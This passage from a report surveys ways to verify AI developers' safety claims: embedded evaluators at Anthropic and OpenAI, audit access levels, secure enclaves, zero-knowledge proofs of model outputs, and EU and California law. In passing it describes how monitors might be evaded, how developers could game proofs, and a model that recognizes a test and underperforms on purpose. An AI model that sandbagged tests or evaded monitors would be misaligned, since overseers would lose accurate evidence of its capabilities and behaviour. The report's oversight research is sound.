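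This should make it easier to test the kind of answer that METR once had to accept on trust. A researcher who wants to know whether a grader saw the chain of thought could look for the code and logs, or ask the engineer who wrote the code, without having to know in advance which document to request. But six people can examine only a small part of a company that employs thousands, so they will still depend on staff to point out problems.

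METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto it. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was redacted. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories.

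The November reviews came out three weeks after this announcement, but their terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so they do not show how the narrower terms will work. A category such as model architecture could be narrow or cover much of the evidence about training, depending on how Anthropic interprets it.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

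Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule may keep useful remarks out of the report, but unlike METR's unpublished checklist answers, an attestation publicly commits the company to a specific statement, which a later discovery could prove false.

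### Can METR be an independent check?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, and METR's researchers know that the company could remove them.

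Gyges also considers METR too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center with some of them. Gyges believes that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which has considerable value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires independence and specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That equity condition does not rule out the ties that worry Gyges.

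The funding connections are less direct. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organization that METR grew out of. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If the $10 million was part of that total, it was about a seventh, a significant share but probably not enough to make METR dependent on one donor. METR has a closer connection to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who once led Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, and helped write the 2025 sabotage report that METR reviewed.

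The reviews are evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. METR publicly called the evidence inadequate in May, criticized the misalignment argument in October and disputed the reading of the threshold in November. However, all five reviews agreed that the risk was low. METR may well have been right each time, but the reviews have not tested whether it would say publicly that Anthropic should not use or release a model, a verdict that would have much more serious consequences.

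Gyges's point about authority matters more for enforcement than for checking a claim. METR does not need the power to halt a release to find out whether Anthropic's monitors work, but it must remain a reviewer long enough to find problems and be free to publish them. Anthropic's waiver of its veto helps with publication, but Anthropic could still remove METR. If it did so after an unfavorable report, outsiders would at least be able to see the removal, and Anthropic's later claims would be harder to believe.

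Staffing is a more practical difficulty. METR has about 35 employees in total, according to a figure Gyges cites. Anthropic has also begun working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. More evaluators would reduce dependence on METR's judgment and relationships, but only if they could examine some of the same evidence. If each studied a separate subject, every finding would still come from a single reviewer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes.

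Governments could make reviewers' position more secure by paying them or guaranteeing their access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on evaluators' funding, access and independence by December 15, 2026. A legal guarantee of access would answer the objection that Anthropic can end METR's access, but it would not affect any friendships between reviewers and Anthropic staff.

### Private judgment or public evidence

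Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Confidential review lets experts see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. The argument is strongest for material such as working attacks on a model's safeguards, which would be dangerous to publish regardless of what it proved. Sharing secrets with a reviewer also carries some risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

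In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for a system built on auditing. An auditor usually compares a company's records with an accepted standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they cannot inspect.

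METR's experience in November supports this argument. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Ten other groups might have interpreted the same data differently, and one of them might have had a convincing reason that METR could not have provided by auditing more carefully.

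But if Anthropic has found effective ways to use AI in research, publishing a detailed account might help its competitors speed up too, worsening the problem that makes this evidence worrying. Cotra's case is therefore weaker for training methods and computing budgets than for evidence about how models misbehave and how often monitors miss it. Descriptions of monitoring failures could help someone evade a monitor, but this risk falls once the developer has fixed the weakness. For the August report, Anthropic could have published the number of failures it knew of, their severity and the share its monitors caught, while withholding the transcripts. Readers could then have estimated how much weaker the monitoring was than it had appeared.

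## Proposals for checking claims without publishing the artifacts

METR could read Anthropic's private records under terms the two organizations had negotiated, which changed from one review to the next. Several proposals would make such checks less dependent on private agreements. Some would set standard levels of access for evaluators and auditors. Others would use special hardware or cryptography to let outsiders check a computation without seeing what went into it. Where neither is available, laws in the European Union and California rely on required disclosures, stored records and penalties for false statements.

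### Standard levels of access for evaluators

Structured access lets outsiders study a model or its records under controlled conditions, without receiving a copy. For example, an evaluator could use an interface to fine-tune the model or read its internal activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022, and Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside research on leading models in 2023. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs.

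The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but the Code doesn't specify what evaluators should receive in each case. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., January 2026) proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to fill this gap.

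| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, chains of thought, several checkpoints, a version without refusal training, and a switch for the filters | Topics left out of the training data, the system prompt, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
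| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds deployment settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

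An evaluator at AL1 could tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to, which a customer often cannot. At AL2, the evaluator could test filtering claims by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text and seeing whether the missing knowledge comes back. Outsiders can otherwise run this test only on open-weight models. At AL3, the evaluator could also compare the developer's published scores with the transcripts behind them.

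Much of the information would still come from the developer. The statements about internal tests at AL1 can be yes-or-no answers, and even at AL3 nothing proves that the developer trained the model on the data it describes. The developer may also keep changing the model during the 20 business days and release something different from what the evaluator tested.

The researchers matched these levels to the Code based on their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. When they wrote the proposal, actual practice fell well short of it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had been given less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They thought the leading companies could achieve AL2.

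### Auditing the company as well as the model

Even thorough testing of Heron does not show whether a thief could copy its weights and run them without the filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes auditing whole companies. Auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions. This would cover models that only employees use, which an audit of public products would miss.

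They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditors | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of one system, and written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
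| AAL-2, months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models, training data, computing records, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

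The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the process claims that outsiders could not check in earlier cases. An AAL-2 auditor would read release checklists and decision records, and could have confirmed whether OpenAI set its thresholds for gpt-oss before seeing the scores. The auditor would also see samples of training logs and could use them to detect a grader that reads the chain of thought, unless the fault was very rare.

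AAL-2 also covers identity claims, because auditors would use statistical tests to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to be downgraded automatically when the company materially changes the model or its safeguards, whereas a system card stays online unaltered after such changes.

At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company is not trying to deceive them and that the areas they sample are typical. Only the two highest levels drop the assumption of honesty, and in January 2026 neither was feasible. The researchers guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late in 2027, if companies and funders invested soon. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes part of the way to AAL-3, but Anthropic can withdraw it.

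### Security, cost, staffing and capture

Giving evaluators deeper access carries security risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers, issue accounts that expire, and show the most sensitive documents only on site. Companies already take similar precautions with financial auditors and with the security firms they hire to attack their networks. These measures protect files well but are less effective at protecting what evaluators remember. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models may unintentionally carry useful ideas to the next company.

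The cost looks modest for the largest developers. Even the upper estimate for AAL-1 is about a seventh of the roughly $4.2 million it would cost to rent the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b, a small model by the standards of the leading companies. An academic group releasing an open model would struggle to pay that much, but Brundage and colleagues recommend these audits only for companies near the frontier.

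Finding enough people is harder. Developers need staff to set up secure access and answer questions, often just before a release. A single liaison and standard terms would reduce that work. Auditors are even scarcer. METR has only about 35 employees, and AAL-3 calls for several accredited firms working for years at each company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hire specialist subcontractors and automate what they can. They also propose an accreditation program, which would help people recognize competent auditors but not quickly train new ones.

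An auditor may also hesitate to offend a company that chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They would limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upward, they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modeled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. Payment rules would not remove the friendships that critics point to at METR, and an oversight body would have to hire from the same small group of experts.

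### Secure enclaves

Much of the security objection would disappear if outsiders could check a computation without seeing the weights or the questions. One way to do this is with a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. When the enclave loads a program, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature on this statement, called an attestation, and learn which program ran.

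*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests inside a secure enclave. The developer loads its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the questions and the grading code. The enclave runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Users could later check that a closed model got the stated score and that the same model is answering them.

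Enclaves have so far been used mostly in pilots. Google's double-blind evaluations use an enclave with a small Gemini model. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, on systems that were also small and not in commercial use.

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip that produces it is secure. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, notes that enclaves depend on proprietary hardware and remain open to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from things like timing or power use. The developer has the most to gain from a false attestation and, because it often has physical access to the machine, the best opportunity to attack the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider security features in chips potentially the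 most precise way to verify how a developer used its computers. But they list unsolved technical problems, including how to trust a chip that a rival country may have designed or made, and would add independent checks such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips.

### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and it relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated how to prove a model's test score this way. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the person who made it.) For Heron, it could work as follows:

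1. The developer publishes *h*, a cryptographic fingerprint of Heron's weights *W*.
2. An outside evaluator chooses *N* questions. Because *h* is already public, the developer can no longer train Heron on them without changing the fingerprint.
3. The developer runs Heron on the questions. Software turns every step of the computation into equations and produces a proof that they all hold.
4. The developer publishes the score *s* and the proof, which anyone can check against *h*.

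The proof establishes that the developer knows weights *W* for which both of these are true:

H(*W*) = *h*

*s* = (number of questions that the model with weights *W* answers correctly) / *N*

In the simplest version, the developer publishes every answer with its proof, which would be dangerous if the test were about weapons. South and colleagues describe a version that takes more computation, in which the developer proves the final score and keeps the individual answers private. If a language model grades the answers, the developer would have to prove the grader's computation too.

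The same fingerprint can expose a provider that secretly switches models. After receiving an answer, a customer can demand a proof that it came from the weights behind *h*. Suppose a provider sends 20% of requests to a cheaper model and customers challenge 20 answers at random. The chance that they challenge at least one substituted answer is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Statistical comparison of the answers can miss substitution on that scale. The provider cannot save the genuine model for test queries, because it sends each answer before learning whether a customer will challenge it. It could refuse a challenge, but the customer would see the refusal.

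### What proofs cost and how large the models are

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested was comparable to GPT-2. Researchers have since applied proof systems to much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion weights. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, handled a 70-billion-weight model by proving only part of the computation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved every layer of a 32-billion-weight model.

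The largest model with a complete proof appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic proved the model's outputs with FlashProve, a system it announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different verification method, cites FlashProve's time for a single proof. Wang adapted the even larger DeepSeek-V3 but timed only some of its components.

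| System | Model | What the researchers proved | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 5 of the computation's 163 parts | 1,259 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds | Yes |
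| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | One matrix multiplication out of many | 204,138 seconds (2.4 days) | Yes |

These times come from different hardware, so they aren't a fair comparison of the systems. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

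That is too slow for proving every answer, but a safety test involves far fewer requests than a day's traffic. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If Heron were the size of Qwen2.5-32B, proving a test of 300 such requests would cost about $19 and take one graphics processor just under eight hours. Proving the three million trials needed to show that harmful answers occur at most about once a day would cost about $192,000. However, Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal those of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, where it could show that a host is running the weights it advertises.

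FlashProve hides the weights. When it handles 24 prompts together, it proves about 111 tokens a second, or one 1,024-token prompt every nine seconds on average. By default it proves only the model's most likely next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At that rate, proving all 868 biology questions in the harder version of the *Deep Ignorance* test would take a little over two hours on one processor.

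A refusal test is harder because the answers are long and the model usually picks each token partly at random. FlashProve has an option that covers whole replies. But according to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, this check is looser, does not cover the random choices, and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. A developer could therefore cut off a reply before its harmful part and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover the random choices and where the model stops.

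Proving only part of the computation saves money but weakens the guarantee. In the 70-billion-weight test, Lim and Yong's system always proved the parts next to the question and the answer, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. A developer that falsified one of those 161 parts on a single question would have a 1.9% chance of being caught. If it falsified the same part for 300 questions, and the evaluator drew a new sample each time, the chance would rise to 99.6%. But a single harmful answer can be enough to refute an absence claim, and a developer that changed only that answer would still have a 1.9% chance of being caught.

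### What a valid proof leaves open

Most of these systems prove the computation of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can vary slightly between machines. The conversion changes some of the answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and Lim and Yong report about 85% for theirs. General test scores may barely move, but refusals can change when a host stores numbers less precisely, so a refusal rate proved for the converted model can't be assumed to hold for the original without a separate test. Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *FlashProve-Next* by proving the computation that a commercial service already runs, including its hidden prompt. Song's proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

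A proof covers only the run that the developer chose to prove. The developer could test many checkpoints in private and prove only the most favorable result, unless it had to publish the model's fingerprint before anyone chose the test questions.

The greatest limitation is that, as Baker and colleagues point out, even a fully verified score does not show whether the test addresses the risk that people care about. If Heron's weapons test consists of 33 trivia questions, a proof makes the score trustworthy but no more relevant to building a weapon. If Heron recognizes the test and underperforms on purpose, the proof will confirm that it gave wrong answers but not reveal that it did so deliberately.

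Process claims need proofs about training, which are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long zero-knowledge proofs of training would take for models with up to 13 billion weights, but it does so by adding up timings of separate operations on synthetic data. Reuel and colleagues list verification of training data, proof of learning and verifiable audits among the field's open problems.

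### Disclosure, records and penalties

Access agreements and proofs depend largely on whether a developer is willing to take part. Law can require disclosure, and it can penalize a false statement even if no outsider could check it when it was made.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving it incorrect or misleading information.

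Developers that sign the Code of Practice send a detailed safety report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and keep the records behind it. The public may see only a summary. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and test a model itself. In effect, the EU has created a confidential tier of review by a public authority that the developer cannot dismiss. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but a developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

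California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could compare the published and unredacted versions, as METR did voluntarily with Anthropic's reports.

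SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Seth and Sankarapu mistakenly write that the law dropped the civil penalties of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but they correctly note that it left out that bill's requirement for outside assessment. They rate SB 53 among the laws whose claims independent verifiers cannot currently check because they lack access.

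The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption might well have protected OpenAI if, before discovering its error, the company had denied that graders saw its models' reasoning. The law is therefore better at deterring lies than at uncovering mistakes, which account for most of the false or doubtful claims about training known so far.

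Penalties for false statements may also encourage vague ones. A specific claim like "We removed 8.42% of documents" could be shown to be false, but it would be very hard to prove that a developer's filtering was not "rigorous". Neither law requires the level of detail that the STREAM standard sets for biology and chemistry tests, so a developer worried about liability has a reason to say less.

Whistleblowing by employees may be the most practical way to expose a specific lie. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, although their value depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal those people are. Whistleblowing is well suited to checking a claim that training data was filtered, because a developer that lied about the filtering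 would need everyone who worked on the data to stay silent.
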